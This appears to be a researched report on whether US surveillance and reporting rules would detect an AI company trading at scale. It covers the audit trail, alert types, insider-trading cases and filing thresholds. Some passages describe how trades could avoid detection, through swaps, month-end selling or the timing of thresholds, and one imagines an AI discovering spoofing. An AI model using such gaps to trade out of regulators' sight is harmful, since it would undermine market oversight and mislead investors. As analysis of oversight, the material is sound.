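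Anyone who followed the fund knew its basic strategy, which was to buy shares in companies that would benefit from AI and borrow to buy more. Hedgeweek's *When leverage becomes systemic* puts the fund's leverage at close to 400% and its total gains since launch at more than 1,000%. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America were its brokers or lenders. Jefferies refused to work with it because it was concerned about the fund's hedging, the positions intended to limit its losses.

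On 24 July 2026, Aschenbrenner sent investors the letter reporting a 439% return after fees for the first half of the year. Brown recounts that a postscript suggested it was a good time to add money. AI and chip shares sold off sharply that month, and prime brokers asked funds with concentrated holdings for more collateral, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds face margin calls amid AI stock sell-off*. Situational Awareness could not keep its portfolio without new money.

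Six days after the letter, the fund sold most of its publicly traded shares to the hedge fund firm Citadel. The fund had to complete the rescue within 24 hours, and Citadel received a discount of about 10%, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *美监管机构传唤华尔街大行 调查暴亏的AI对冲基金Situational Awareness* (2026). Citadel's main fund gained 5.9% in July, its best month in years, according to International Business Times' *Citadel Bought Assets From Collapsed Situational Awareness At a Discount* (2026). Citadel later unwound the positions at a profit, and Risk.net named it *Hedge fund of the year* (2026).

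Situational Awareness's portfolio lost 67% of its value in July, according to KSL's *JPMorgan curbed lending to Situational Awareness after AI losses, source says*. With fourfold leverage on the whole portfolio, a fall of about 17% in its holdings would have been enough to cause that loss.

Investors who had been in the fund since January were still well ahead. The fund had multiplied their money by 5.39 in the first half and then lost 65% in the third quarter, which left them with 5.39 × 0.35, or about 1.89 times the original sum. That agrees with the 88.5% gain for the year to September in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Even after the fund's near-collapse, its return was more than three times what TCI made in TCI's record year.

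Jane Street, which had invested in the fund, lost about $15 billion in July, partly on that investment and partly on bets on Asian shares, according to Doherty and colleagues. The Financial Times broke the news in August, after Jane Street had described the impact while trying to refinance billions of dollars of debt. A private firm that borrows from bond investors has to tell them a lot about its results, and they may tell others.

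Regulators' questions also became public in August. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, confirmed a New York Times report that the SEC had demanded information from the fund's banks. According to Dina, the subpoenas went to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. The SEC wanted to know when the fund had traded and what it had told its lenders about its borrowing, and it ordered the banks to preserve their records. The SEC has accused nobody of wrongdoing. A source told reporters in August that it was still gathering information, and as of early December 2026, no charges or decision to close the inquiry had been publicly reported.

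On 21 September the Financial Times reported that the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England were asking banks about their exposure to large trading firms. Reuters, whose summary appears in the Business Times as *Jane Street’s US$15 billion loss prompts Fed, BoE scrutiny* (2026), could not immediately verify the report. The central banks wanted to know how the exposures had changed during the trading day and how the banks' risk controls had worked. Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks’ trading-firm exposures* names Jane Street and Citadel Securities among the firms, and explains that a bank that checks its exposure only at the end of the day can miss a dangerous rise during trading.

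JPMorgan stopped lending to the fund after the losses, while the other three banks kept it as a client. By November, Aschenbrenner was talking to prime brokers about borrowing again, and Jefferies was among the banks under discussion.

### Why the questions came after the losses

Lenders and regulators may tolerate gains and act on losses, which would explain this order of events. Brown argues that the banks should have limited the fund's borrowing while it was making gains, but instead stood aside and then protected themselves once it was losing money. Credit Suisse's behaviour towards Archegos fits this explanation well, as does JPMorgan's decision to leave only after the crash. The margin formula also supports it, because it rewards a client for gains and penalises it for losses.

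The other explanation is that there was nothing to act on. Situational Awareness had told its investors about its gains, its founder had published the reasoning behind its bets, and AI shares had risen enormously. Borrowing money to buy shares is legal. A regulator that examined the fund in June would have found a risky portfolio and an obvious reason for its success.

The fund said regulators could be expected to examine funds that "are high profile, produce significant returns, or have particularly dramatic drawdowns" (large falls from a peak). If so, an extraordinary gain could bring an inquiry even without a loss. But the fund was defending its reputation when it said this. All three conditions also applied to it by August, so the subpoenas don't show which one mattered. SEC inquiries are confidential, so the SEC could have begun looking at the fund during its rise without the press finding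 out.

Jefferies turned the fund away before the collapse. By 29 July, the day before the sale to Citadel, the Bank of England was examining how banks in London financed bets on a few AI-related Asian companies, according to 东方财富网's *英国央行据悉评估主经纪商对亚洲股票的风险敞口* (2026). That weakens the claim that regulators wait for a disaster, although the shares had already started to fall. But Jefferies and the Bank of England were concerned about risk, and neither appears to have asked whether the profits were suspiciously high.

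Lenders seem to have allowed so much borrowing because they tolerated gains, and nobody seems to have investigated where the profits came from because they were lawful and public. The second explanation matters more for an AI company trading in secret, because its profits might have no obvious cause. We can't tell from Archegos or Situational Awareness what a lender would do in that case, since both had borrowed to buy shares that were rising.

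Renaissance Technologies is a better test because its Medallion fund made large, steady profits from models outsiders did not understand, and it needed banks to finance its trades. In 2014 a US Senate subcommittee published an investigation of the arrangements that Deutsche Bank and Barclays had provided to Renaissance for more than a decade. The banks knew the trades were extremely profitable and were glad to keep the business. The senators asked whether Renaissance had used the arrangements to pay a lower tax rate on short-term gains, not how its models beat the market. In 2021 its current and former executives agreed to a settlement with the tax authority that could cost them as much as $7 billion.

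## How regulators and exchanges search trading data

Regulators and exchanges monitor trading to find people who have cheated, whereas lenders mainly want to know whether a client can repay them. In US shares and options, regulators and exchanges can see far more than any single bank, because one database holds every order. However, their searches concentrate on a few kinds of suspicious behaviour, and a large profit alone seldom triggers a search.

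### One trade, from order to referral

The engineer at the AI lab bought $20,000 of call options on a clothing chain shortly before it reported a good quarter. The engineer's broker has to report the order to the Consolidated Audit Trail by eight o'clock on the next trading morning. The report covers when the broker received the order, where the broker sent it, any change or cancellation, and the resulting trade. The system links these steps so that regulators can follow an order from one firm to another. CAT LLC (2026), the company through which the exchanges and FINRA jointly own the audit trail, says the raw data are available after two days and the linked data after six. Both deadlines are a day later than before, which saves up to $2 million a year.

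The records identify the engineer by a customer number instead of a name. The broker puts the engineer's Social Security number through a formula and sends the result to a separate part of the system, which transforms it again to produce the customer number. The broker never sees that number. Because every broker starts from the same Social Security number, the engineer has the same customer number at every broker. Regulators can therefore collect all of the engineer's trades in shares and listed options without knowing who the engineer is.

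FINRA runs automated searches of trading data, which it calls "patterns". In 2025 its surveillance covered all trading in US-listed shares and options, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. If a clothing chain's shares jump after it publishes its results, one of these searches might pick out accounts that bought call options in the days before. An analyst then checks how each order compares with the account's usual trades, whether a published rumour or forecast would explain it, and whether other accounts made the same bet.

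If the trade still looks odd, the analyst uses the audit trail to find the broker that reported the account, then asks that broker who the customer is. Regulators send most requests of this kind through a system called electronic blue sheets, and brokers usually have ten business days to answer. Under the rules described in the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the answer must include the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer, so the analyst would learn that the buyer worked for an AI lab. If the analyst waited for the linked order data before sending the request, the name could arrive about three weeks after the trade.

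FINRA also asks the clothing chain who knew the results early. It shows those people a list of the traders and asks whether they recognise anyone. Nobody recognises the engineer, and the analyst closes the file. If the chain's finance director had turned out to be the engineer's cousin, FINRA would probably have referred the case to the SEC. FINRA can't pursue the engineer itself, because its authority generally covers only brokerage firms and the people who work for them, as Smith (2026) explained to Congress on its behalf. The SEC can order people outside the industry to hand over documents and testify.

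An exchange would follow much the same steps for trades on its own market. Most US exchanges pay FINRA to do this work, and FINRA carries out most or all of the exchanges' searches across several markets, according to the brokers' trade association, SIFMA (2026).

The audit trail doesn't cover futures, bonds or swaps. Regulators collect data on those separately. When a bank buys shares to cover a client's swap, the audit trail shows only the bank's purchase, so most of Archegos's positions would not have appeared there under its name. SIFMA warns that regulators could be unable to see some share trading if the SEC lets people trade digital tokens that represent shares without using an exchange or broker.

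### From trillions of events to a few referrals

The audit trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024, up from 109 trillion in 2022. When the SEC approved the system in 2016, it expected fewer than 15 trillion a year. CAT LLC reports an average of 788 billion events a day in the first quarter of 2026, with a peak of 1.1 trillion. Much of the growth comes from market makers, whose computers constantly update their option prices. SEC staff counted about 8.8 billion option quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion by March 2025.

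FINRA refers very few cases from all this trading data to the SEC, other regulators and law enforcement. Its *Key Statistics* gives the number of market-abuse referrals each year.

| Year | Market events FINRA processed per day | Market-abuse referrals in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 315 billion | 1,781 |
| 2021 | 337 billion | 1,651 |
| 2022 | 521 billion | 1,615 |
| 2023 | 546 billion | 1,935 |
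| 2024 | 716 billion | 1,369 |

The 2024 figure averages between five and six referrals per trading day, across all kinds of market abuse combined. Events more than doubled over the period, while referrals fell by almost a quarter. This doesn't necessarily mean surveillance got worse, since a billion extra quotes from a market maker add no new suspects. FINRA's yearly figures don't include alerts, so they don't show how many suspicious trades its analysts looked at and dismissed.

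SEC staff divide their attention between FINRA's referrals and reports from the public, whistleblowers and other agencies. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received 45,130 tips, complaints and referrals on all subjects and brought 583 enforcement actions.

In Britain and the EU, brokers and exchanges have a more direct duty to report suspicious trading. They must run systems to detect insider dealing and manipulation. Once they reasonably suspect either, they must send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report without delay, even if the order never led to a trade. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority receives several thousand of these reports a year, most about suspected insider dealing.

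European and British regulators also get a separate report on each trade by the end of the next working day, and this one identifies the client. It gives an individual's name, date of birth and identification number, or a company's international identifier. If an investment firm's algorithm chose the trade, the report includes the firm's code for that algorithm. Regulators can tell from the code that a computer made the decision, but not how capable the algorithm was. An AI company that traded through a broker would appear as the client, without an algorithm code.

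### Removing names from the US audit trail

The US, by contrast, is collecting less personal information about customers. The audit trail's original design included their names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers. In 2020 the SEC allowed the system to omit Social Security numbers and full birth dates, and in February 2025 it let brokers stop reporting the names, addresses and birth years of American individuals.

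In January 2026 the SEC extended this to everyone, including companies and foreigners, and required the deletion of names already in the database. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) schedules this work over more than a year, with the first step hiding the names from regulators after about three months. The SEC has since also dropped the requirement to include the identification numbers it gives large traders.

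The SEC mainly argued that hackers had become so capable that the convenience of having the names no longer justified the risk of keeping them. Nobody is known to have broken into the audit trail, but a thief who did could use the names, addresses and birth years to impersonate investors and get into their accounts.

The industry group SIFMA told the SEC that once a regulator has linked a person to a customer number, it can follow that person's trading indefinitely, even without evidence of wrongdoing. Removing names doesn't prevent this, because the customer numbers remain. Another industry group, the Financial Information Forum, pointed out that there are only a billion possible Social Security numbers, so anyone who obtained the brokers' transformed versions could run all billion through the formula and see which matched. CAT LLC replied that it keeps the transformed values in an isolated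 database that very few people can access.

The other argument for removing the names was cost. In 2016 the SEC expected the audit trail to cost about $56 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was about $249 million, paid mostly by brokers and ultimately their customers. By June 2026 the exchanges and FINRA had cut the annual budget to about $147 million, according to CAT LLC. Removing the names accounts for $7 million to $9 million of the annual savings, about 5% of the budget, after a one-off cost of around $5 million. That is too little to decide the matter, so the case for removing them rests mostly on security. A separate change that lets the system delete most data older than three years saves much more.

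Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed the removal. It argued that the SEC would be slower to spot illegal trading and identify the people responsible, which the audit trail was built partly to help it do. The exchanges and FINRA replied that the delay would rarely matter. The SEC admitted that some work would become slower, because staff had occasionally been able to close a case without contacting a broker. It thought waiting for a name would make little difference to most investigations but could delay urgent work, such as working out the causes of a market crash. SEC staff made 5,109 blue-sheet requests in 2024, which produced 201,605 letters to brokers, and the SEC expects requests to increase.

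The change has a larger effect on searches that begin with a name. Suppose a former employee of an AI lab tells the SEC that a colleague is making very large profits in the stock market. Staff could once have searched the audit trail for the colleague's name. Now they need the colleague's Social Security number or the name of the colleague's broker. Without either, they might have to write to many brokers, and the SEC thinks they could decide that this is impractical. A tip about a company is easier to check, because staff can still search by its taxpayer number, which listed companies print on their public filings. Foreign individuals are harder to trace, because someone who shows one broker a passport and another a residence permit may have two customer numbers.

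In April 2026 the SEC opened a wider review, asking the public whether the audit trail was still needed, who should pay for it and how to replace blue sheets. Blue sheets have no field for the audit trail's account codes, so regulators can't link the two automatically. Brokers want a single secure system in which a regulator submits an account code and gets back a name. FINRA is considering how to build one. SIFMA also wants the SEC to pause the deletion of older data because it fears regulators will ask brokers for the same records instead.

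The SEC's chair announced a larger reform in August (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). He told staff to draft a rule under which exchanges, FINRA and brokers would report directly to the SEC or a body it chooses. The SEC would take over responsibility for the system and look for ways to fund it from public money and transaction fees. It would keep the existing computers and reporting formats, and the change would probably not be complete until late 2027. The plan concerns who runs and pays for the database, so it should have little effect on what regulators can find there.

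### What sets off an alert

After a takeover bid or surprising results, the best-known alerts flag accounts that bought shortly before the price rose or sold shortly before it fell. Options that will soon expire attract particular attention because they are cheap and pay off only if the price moves quickly. Someone who knows the date and content of an announcement has an obvious reason to buy them.

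Other alerts compare an account's trades with its own trading history. The engineer's $20,000 bet would stand out in an account that had only held index funds, but it would look more ordinary if the engineer had made similar bets before fifty other companies announced results, and lost many of them.

Software can also look for accounts that trade alike, since people who share a tip tend to buy the same thing at about the same time. Colleagues who followed the same AI's advice could set off this kind of alert by accident. If five people at one lab bought the same little-known options within an hour, they would appear to share a source inside the company they were betting on. The blue-sheet answers would then show that all five had the same employer.

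A fourth group of alerts is for detecting manipulation. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large orders they don't intend to complete, to make others think demand has risen, and then cancels them. Blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they don't show this, but the audit trail includes cancelled orders. An AI that discovered such a trick could trigger an alert even if it made very little money, because the software reacts to the pattern of orders.

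Profit is harder to search for than any of these patterns. The audit trail consists of orders and trades, so staff have to calculate a trader's gains from those. The result may be misleading if the trader also holds futures or swaps, because losses on them could outweigh an apparent profit on shares.

### Starting from the news or from the trader

Most of these searches begin with a company or a share. The SEC's Market Abuse Unit, formed in 2010, also runs searches that begin with traders. Its analysts use the trading histories that brokers have supplied over the years to look for people who succeed implausibly often, or whose trades keep matching someone else's, across many companies. They then ask what those people might have known.

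A search for traders who win suspiciously often will also find many who were lucky. Suppose each trade is an independent bet with an even chance of success. The table shows how often a trader with no skill would match or beat each of three invented records.

| Record | Chance without skill | Expected number among a million unskilled traders |
|---|---|---|
| 30 wins in 40 trades | About 1 in 900 | About 1,100 |
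| 5,200 wins in 10,000 trades | About 1 in 30,000 | About 33 |
| 300 wins in 400 trades | Far below 1 in a trillion | None |

Luck could plausibly explain a 75% success rate over 40 trades, but not over 400. In practice the evidence builds up more slowly, because bets on similar shares tend to win and lose together. Win rates also don't measure the size of the wins. Someone who buys cheap options may lose nine times out of ten and still make a large profit.

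This approach can find people whose trades are unrelated to company announcements. In December 2022 the SEC accused an employee of a large asset manager of telling an associate about the firm's big orders before they reached the market, which let the associate buy before the firm pushed the price up and sell afterwards. The scheme made at least $47 million over several years, and CAT LLC credits audit-trail data with uncovering it. A search around company news would probably have missed these trades. Investigators could explain the profits because the associate's trades repeatedly came just before the asset manager's.

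### The M-13 case

In the case of Vladislav Klyushin, investigators found that trades on hundreds of corporate announcements had a feature in common. Klyushin owned M-13, a Moscow technology company that offered to test its clients' computer security. From January 2018 to September 2020, he and several associates traded on American companies' results before the companies published them.

They got the results from two filing agents, firms that help companies prepare and submit reports to the SEC. Hackers used stolen employee passwords to enter the agents' networks and download reports that were about to come out. The group bought shares likely to rise on the news and bet against those likely to fall.

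US prosecutors put the group's total profit at about $93 million. The group had turned about $9 million into nearly $100 million, a return of more than 900%, while the broad stock market rose by about 25%. Klyushin's own stake grew from about $2 million to nearly $21 million. Swiss police arrested him in March 2021, and Switzerland extradited him to the US that December. A Boston jury convicted him in February 2023, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. He returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

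The jury heard that if the trades had no connection with the companies' choice of filing agent, the chance of such a trading pattern was less than one in a trillion. This figure was about which companies the group chose, not how often its trades made money. Suppose, for example, that the two agents had handled the filings of half of all listed companies. If someone picked 40 companies without regard to filing agent, the chance that all 40 were clients of those two would be 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion.

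A very good forecaster might have matched the group's returns but would have had no reason to prefer the clients of two filing agents. The statistics therefore suggested that the information came from those agents. Prosecutors confirmed the theft with computer records of the break-ins and evidence linking the hackers to the traders.

The case also gives a rough idea of how long a group can keep making extraordinary profits. The group traded for more than two and a half years on the kind of announcement that surveillance systems monitor most closely, and its returns were far higher than those of any large hedge fund. Investigators may have become suspicious well before the arrest, but the group was still making money in 2020.

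### How much insider trading goes unpunished

M-13's traders were caught in the end, but many others are not. The finance researchers Vinay Patel and Tālis Putniņš estimated how many by separating two probabilities that prosecution figures mix together:

chance of prosecution = chance that insider trading happens × chance that someone detects and prosecutes it

Researchers can observe only the insider trading that is prosecuted. To estimate how often it happens and how likely it is to be detected, they need factors that are likely to affect one but not the other. For instance, a larger budget for the regulator should make detection more likely without affecting whether a particular company's staff have a secret worth trading on. Patel and Putniņš used American prosecutions to estimate that insider trading takes place before about one in five takeovers and one in twenty quarterly results announcements.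 They estimated that about 15% of it leads to a prosecution.

Patrick Augustin, Menachem Brenner and Marti Subrahmanyam studied option trading before 1,859 US takeover announcements between 1996 and 2012. They found unusually high trading volume in the target company's options shortly before about 25% of the announcements. The increase was greatest in short-dated call options that would pay off only after a large rise in the share price. The researchers thought that rumours, speculation and other innocent causes were unlikely to explain more than half of the unusual activity. The SEC had brought insider trading cases over about 8% of the takeovers, so it had acted on at most about a third of those with unusual volume.

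Neither study measures how often regulators *notice* suspicious trading. An analyst may flag a trade and identify the trader, but the SEC may still decide it can't prove where the information came from. The share of cases that someone flags is therefore probably higher than 15%. The estimates also depend on statistical assumptions, since nobody has a complete list of illegal trades to check the estimates against.

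Both studies concern insider trading before announcements. Surveillance systems are designed to catch this crime, and anyone can look up the announcement dates afterwards. If most of it still goes unpunished, there is little reason to expect the same systems to be better at picking out a lawful trader who is very good.

### Skilled trading that follows no announcement

Suppose an AI company trades thousands of shares a day on small price differences. It wins slightly more often than it loses, and it trades no more often before company news than at any other time. Alerts built around announcements would find very little. The company's trades would also be consistent with its own history, and if it didn't manipulate prices, the manipulation alerts should not go off.

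A search that groups trades by customer could find a trader who makes small gains on many trades, because the audit trail records all of a customer's orders under the same number. If the trades were independent, a 55% success rate over 10,000 of them would almost certainly not be luck. But the same search would also return market makers and quantitative funds, which trade in the same way. Regulators know the largest of these firms well. A company that had only recently begun to trade might attract more curiosity, but success on this scale would mainly suggest that it had built a good trading system.

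Deleting older data makes slow, steady success harder to detect. With only three years of records, a trader needs a Sharpe ratio of at least 5 ÷ √3, or about 2.9, to reach a t-statistic of 5. An AI with a ratio of 10 would still reach that threshold easily, but most successful human investors would not. Regulators can keep their own copies or ask brokers for older records, though they would first need a reason to look.

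Once analysts looked, they would search for something the trades had in common, like the filing agents in the M-13 case or the asset manager's orders in the front-running case. If an AI had made the trades using only public data, the analysts would find no such link to a leak. They might suspect a source they had not yet found, or accept that the company was good at trading. No public case shows what they would do, since regulators rarely announce that they looked into a successful trader and found nothing illegal.

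An AI that specialised in predicting company results would be much more conspicuous to FINRA's analysts and its owner's broker. Each inquiry might find no leak, like the one into the engineer, but after a dozen, investigators would have reason to suspect another hack. They would then check whether the companies shared a filing agent, law firm or bank. If the AI had traded on companies of every kind, they would find no such connection and would have a long list of unexplained, well-timed trades by an AI company.

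## Reports that a trader must file once large enough

Anyone who trades or holds more than a set amount has to identify themselves to regulators, or their broker has to do it for them. Analysts who search trading data start from a suspicious pattern, but these reports are required even when nothing looks suspicious. An AI company that traded on a large scale would therefore come to regulators' attention even if none of its trades set off an alert.

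### The main thresholds

These are the American rules as of December 2026, except for the short-position report, which starts in 2028. Brokers file the reports on options and futures positions, while the trader or fund manager files the others.

| Report | What counts, and the level | Who sees it | How soon | Does it show profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large trader (Form 13H) | Listed shares and options bought plus sold: $20 million or 2 million shares in a day, or $200 million or 20 million shares in a month | The SEC | Normally within 10 days | No |
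| Form 13F | US-listed holdings of $100 million at any month-end | The public | 45 days after each quarter, but the first only after year-end | No |
| Schedules 13D and 13G | More than 5% of a class of a company's voting shares | The public | Five business days for 13D, longer for some 13G filers | No, but 13D lists recent trades and prices |
| Large options positions | 200 contracts on the same side of one share | FINRA, exchanges and the SEC | Next business day | No |
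| CFTC reportable positions | Futures held at the end of the day, from 25 contracts upwards depending on the market | The CFTC; the public sees weekly totals | Next business day | No |
| Exchange accountability levels | Futures positions above a level the exchange sets | The exchange | When the exchange asks | No |
| Short positions (Form SHO), from 2028 | A monthly average of $10 million or 2.5% of a listed company's shares | The SEC; the public sees totals | 14 days after month-end | No |
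| Form PF | $150 million in private funds under management | The SEC, the CFTC and a council of financial regulators | 120 days after year-end, or 60 days after each quarter for large hedge fund managers | Yes, fund returns |

### Registering as a large trader

The SEC's large-trader rule is based on how much someone trades, so it covers even a trader who ends every day holding nothing. The SEC adopted it in 2011 to help with investigations and to identify who was trading during sharp market moves, according to its *Large Trader Reporting* (2011).

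Traders add up everything they buy and sell, without subtracting one from the other. Someone who buys $10 million of shares in the morning and sells them for $10 million in the afternoon has reached the daily level. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Large Trader Reporting* (2017) explains that traders may value an option on a share at the price they paid for it, but the number of shares the option covers also counts. A standard contract covers 100 shares, so a trader who bought 20,000 contracts at 10 cents a share would become a large trader by spending $200,000.

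The trader then files Form 13H, which identifies the trader, its affiliates and its brokers and describes its operations. The trader must file "promptly", which the SEC normally takes to mean within 10 days, according to *Large Trader Reporting Requirement*, a help page from the broker Firstrade. The form is confidential. The SEC assigns the trader a number, which the trader gives to every broker it uses. Under the rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), brokers must have records of a large trader's transactions ready by the morning after they take place, and the SEC can require the records as early as the day after it asks for them.

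Individuals have to register too. If a customer passes the threshold without registering, the broker is supposed to notice and tell the customer about the rule, but it needs to count only the trades it handles. A customer who trades $15 million through each of two brokers on the same day is legally a large trader, although neither broker can tell. FINRA's *Large Trader Reporting* also reports that some brokers did not monitor for unregistered large traders at all.

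The Financial Information Forum told the SEC that broker monitoring was ineffective for this reason. It suggested that the SEC search the audit trail for customer numbers that had passed the threshold but had no large-trader number attached. In April 2026, the SEC asked whether this would still work, since it had just removed large-trader numbers from the audit trail.

### Form 13F

Congress created Form 13F in 1975 to let the public see what institutional investors own. An "institutional investment manager" must file it after holding at least $100 million of US-listed shares and similar securities on the last trading day of any month.

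The term "institutional investment manager" covers more than fund managers. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), it includes any company that buys and sells securities for its own account, so an AI company that invested its own money would count. It also includes a person who manages someone else's money, but not a person who trades only their own. An engineer who managed $100 million of shares for colleagues would therefore have to file Form 13F, but not one who only held $500 million of shares in a personal account.

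A company that meets the test for the first time files nothing until the calendar year is over. An AI company that first holds $100 million of shares at the end of January 2027 would not have to file until 14 February 2028, more than a year later, and its report would list what it held on 31 December 2027. The deadline would be the same if it first met the test at the end of December 2027. The company must then report for each of the next three quarters, within 45 days of the quarter's end, even if it has sold most of its shares.

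Technology companies do file Form 13F reports. Nvidia filed its first in February 2024, a few months after the chip designer Arm, in which it held a stake, went public. The report also showed a stake of less than $4 million in the voice-software company SoundHound, whose shares rose more than 60% the next day. Investors evidently read a famous company's first report closely, though here they were interested in what Nvidia owned, not how much it had made.

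The form lists each company's name, the type of security, the number of shares and their value at the end of the quarter. It does not give purchase prices or dates, so a reader can only estimate the profit by assuming that the holder kept the same shares between reports. That may be reasonable for an investor who rarely trades, but it doesn't work for one who trades often. The daily trader described earlier, who sold everything by the end of each day, would hold nothing at any month-end and so would never have to file.

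Managers leave out short positions, options they have sold, shares listed only abroad, mutual funds, cash, currencies, futures and most swaps and bonds. A fund that owned $200 million of a company's shares and had also sold $200 million of them short would therefore appear to be betting heavily on the company. Managers report options they have bought at the value of the shares the options cover, so a fund that paid $5 million for options on $100 million of shares would appear to have a $100 million position.

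A manager can ask the SEC to keep particular holdings confidential, for example while it is still building a position or betting on whether a merger will go through. It must justify the request for each security, and can initially ask for up to a year of confidentiality. The SEC still receives the full list, and the manager must say in the public version that holdings are missing. If the SEC refuses, or the period runs out, the manager has six business days to publish the missing holdings. Holdings that belong to an identifiable individual can stay confidential indefinitely.

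### Large stakes, options and futures

An investor who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares also has to report publicly, as Hodgson Russ' *SEC Reporting Obligations under Section 13 of the Exchange Act* explains. Investors who may try to influence the company file Schedule 13D, and most passive ones can file the shorter Schedule 13G. Schedule 13D includes the source of the investor's money and its trades in the shares over the previous 60 days, with prices. Readers could use these prices to work out the gain on a recent purchase, but only for that one company. Few trading strategies would reach the 5% threshold in a large company, since 5% of a company worth $20 billion costs $1 billion.

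Options have a far lower threshold. A broker must report any customer with 200 or more options contracts on the same side of the market in one stock. Bought calls and sold puts count together, because both gain when the stock rises. If the engineer's calls on the clothing chain cost $1 a share, the $20,000 bought exactly 200 contracts. The broker would then have reported the position by the next business day, before the chain published its results. Exchanges and FINRA use these reports mainly to enforce limits on the size of options positions and to look for manipulation.

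Futures brokers send the CFTC a daily report on every customer whose position in a contract reaches a set level. For American crude oil, the level is 350 contracts, or 350,000 barrels. The CFTC can then require the trader to say who owns and controls the account. Each week it publishes the total positions of several types of trader, without names.

Exchanges also set accountability levels for many futures. Once a trader's position exceeds one, the exchange can ask about its purpose and the strategy behind it, and can order the trader not to add to it. Of the reports in the table, this is the most likely to lead to a direct question about method. But exchange staff want to know whether the position could disrupt the market, so a general description of the strategy may be enough.

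### Short positions and private funds

Short sellers in the US do not yet have to report their positions to the SEC each month. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that would require managers with large short positions to report them confidentially, while the public would see only totals for each stock, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Further Delays Compliance Dates* (2026). In August 2025 a federal appeals court told the SEC to reconsider the combined cost of this rule and one on securities lending, but left both in place. That December, the SEC postponed the short-position rule to January 2028, according to Free Writings' *SEC Order Delays Compliance Dates for Securities Lending Reporting* (2025). The first reports are due in February 2028. If an AI lab bet against a competitor's shares before publishing a better model, its broker would know and the audit trail would contain the trades,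 but the lab would not have to report the position. In the EU, by contrast, a short seller must publish a position once it reaches 0.5% of a company's shares.

Managers of private funds, such as hedge funds, file Form PF, a confidential report that helps regulators watch for dangers to the financial system. A manager currently has to file if it is registered with the SEC and manages at least $150 million in private funds, according to RIA Compliance Consultants' *Frequently Asked Questions*. A manager with $1.5 billion or more in hedge funds counts as a large hedge fund adviser and must report every quarter, in more detail.

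Managers report each fund's returns on Form PF, so regulators could use it to find a fund that was doing implausibly well. A large hedge fund adviser must also tell the SEC within 72 hours if a big fund has certain kinds of trouble, such as losing about 20% of its value within ten business days or failing to meet a margin call. It doesn't have to report a gain this way, however large. A company that trades only its own money does not file Form PF, because it manages no fund for others.

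### Accounts under common control

Most of these rules add together accounts that the same person or company controls. Under the large-trader rule, a company must include the trades of every business it controls, and the Code of Federal Regulations presumes that it controls a business if it holds at least 25% of the voting shares. If an AI company had three trading subsidiaries that each traded $8 million in a day, the parent would be a large trader because the group's trades would total $24 million. Trades that employees make as part of their job count as their employer's, and nobody may split accounts to avoid registering.

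Form 13F treats a parent as the manager of any account its subsidiary manages. The parent can report the subsidiary's holdings, or the subsidiary can report them while the parent files a short notice naming the subsidiary. If both companies pass $100 million, readers could use these filings to connect an unfamiliar trading company to a well-known AI lab. But the filings don't have to separate holdings by team or strategy, so shares that a model picked could appear in the same total as shares that the finance department bought.

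Futures rules can combine accounts in which the same trader has a 10% financial interest. For the 5% reports, people who agree to act together in buying, holding or selling a company's shares count as one group, even if none of them controls the others.

These rules are better suited to a company than to a few insiders. Colleagues who each use the same model to trade their own savings do not control one another, so the rules generally treat them as unrelated unless they have agreed to act together or one of them runs all the accounts.

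### Swaps and other instruments

When a bank buys shares to cover a client's swap, public filings name the bank, not the client, as the holder, as happened with Archegos. Form 13F leaves out most swaps, the large-trader rule does not count them, and a swap that pays only cash does not usually count towards the 5% reporting threshold.

Regulators have some view of swaps on American shares because dealers have had to report them, along with the client's identity, to central databases since 2021. In December 2021 the SEC proposed making very large positions public, but it withdrew the plan in June 2025. British and EU rules count share swaps towards the large shareholdings that must be reported publicly, starting at 3% of voting rights for a British company.

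Someone who found no Form 13F for an AI company could conclude very little. The company might hold its positions through swaps, trade mainly currencies or government bonds, sell everything before the end of each month, or have started trading too recently for its first report to be due.

### Plans to raise the thresholds

The SEC last tried to change the Form 13F filing threshold in July 2020, when it proposed raising it from $100 million to $3.5 billion to reflect the stock market's growth since 1975. It estimated that about nine in ten managers would no longer have to file, and that the rest would still account for about 90% of the holdings by value. Most commenters opposed the change, including listed companies that use the reports to find out who owns their shares. The SEC never adopted it, and the threshold was still $100 million in June 2026, according to the online text of the federal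 rule, the eCFR's *Reporting by institutional investment managers of information with respect to accounts*.

The large-trader levels have not changed since 2011. In February, an individual investor asked the SEC to double them and then adjust them every few years (Khan, 2026, *Petition for Rulemaking to Modernize the Identifying Activity Level Thresholds*). Khan argues that the rule now captures people who are no longer large relative to the market, which makes the data less useful and more costly to provide. According to the petition, daily trading has grown about 2.5 times, from about 7.8 billion shares to 19.4 billion. The petition also puts the value of daily trading at $112.8 billion in 2026, but that implies an average share price below $6, so the share counts are probably a better guide.

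Two months later, in a list of questions for the public, the SEC asked whether it should raise the levels fivefold as a possible way to save costs. The new levels would be $100 million or 10 million shares in a day and $1 billion or 100 million shares in a month. The increase would more than make up for the growth in share volume and slightly exceed the rise in the total value of American shares, which Khan puts at just over four times. The SEC would have to make a formal proposal before changing the rule.

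The plan for Form PF is further along. On 20 April 2026 the SEC and CFTC proposed raising the basic filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion, and the threshold for large hedge fund advisers from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. Mayer Brown's *SEC and CFTC Propose Sweeping Amendments to Form PF* (2026) gives the regulators' estimates of what the form would still cover.

| | Now | Under the proposal |
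|---|---|---|
| Share of SEC-registered private fund advisers that file | 70% | 40% |
| Share of private fund assets they manage | 96% | 94% |
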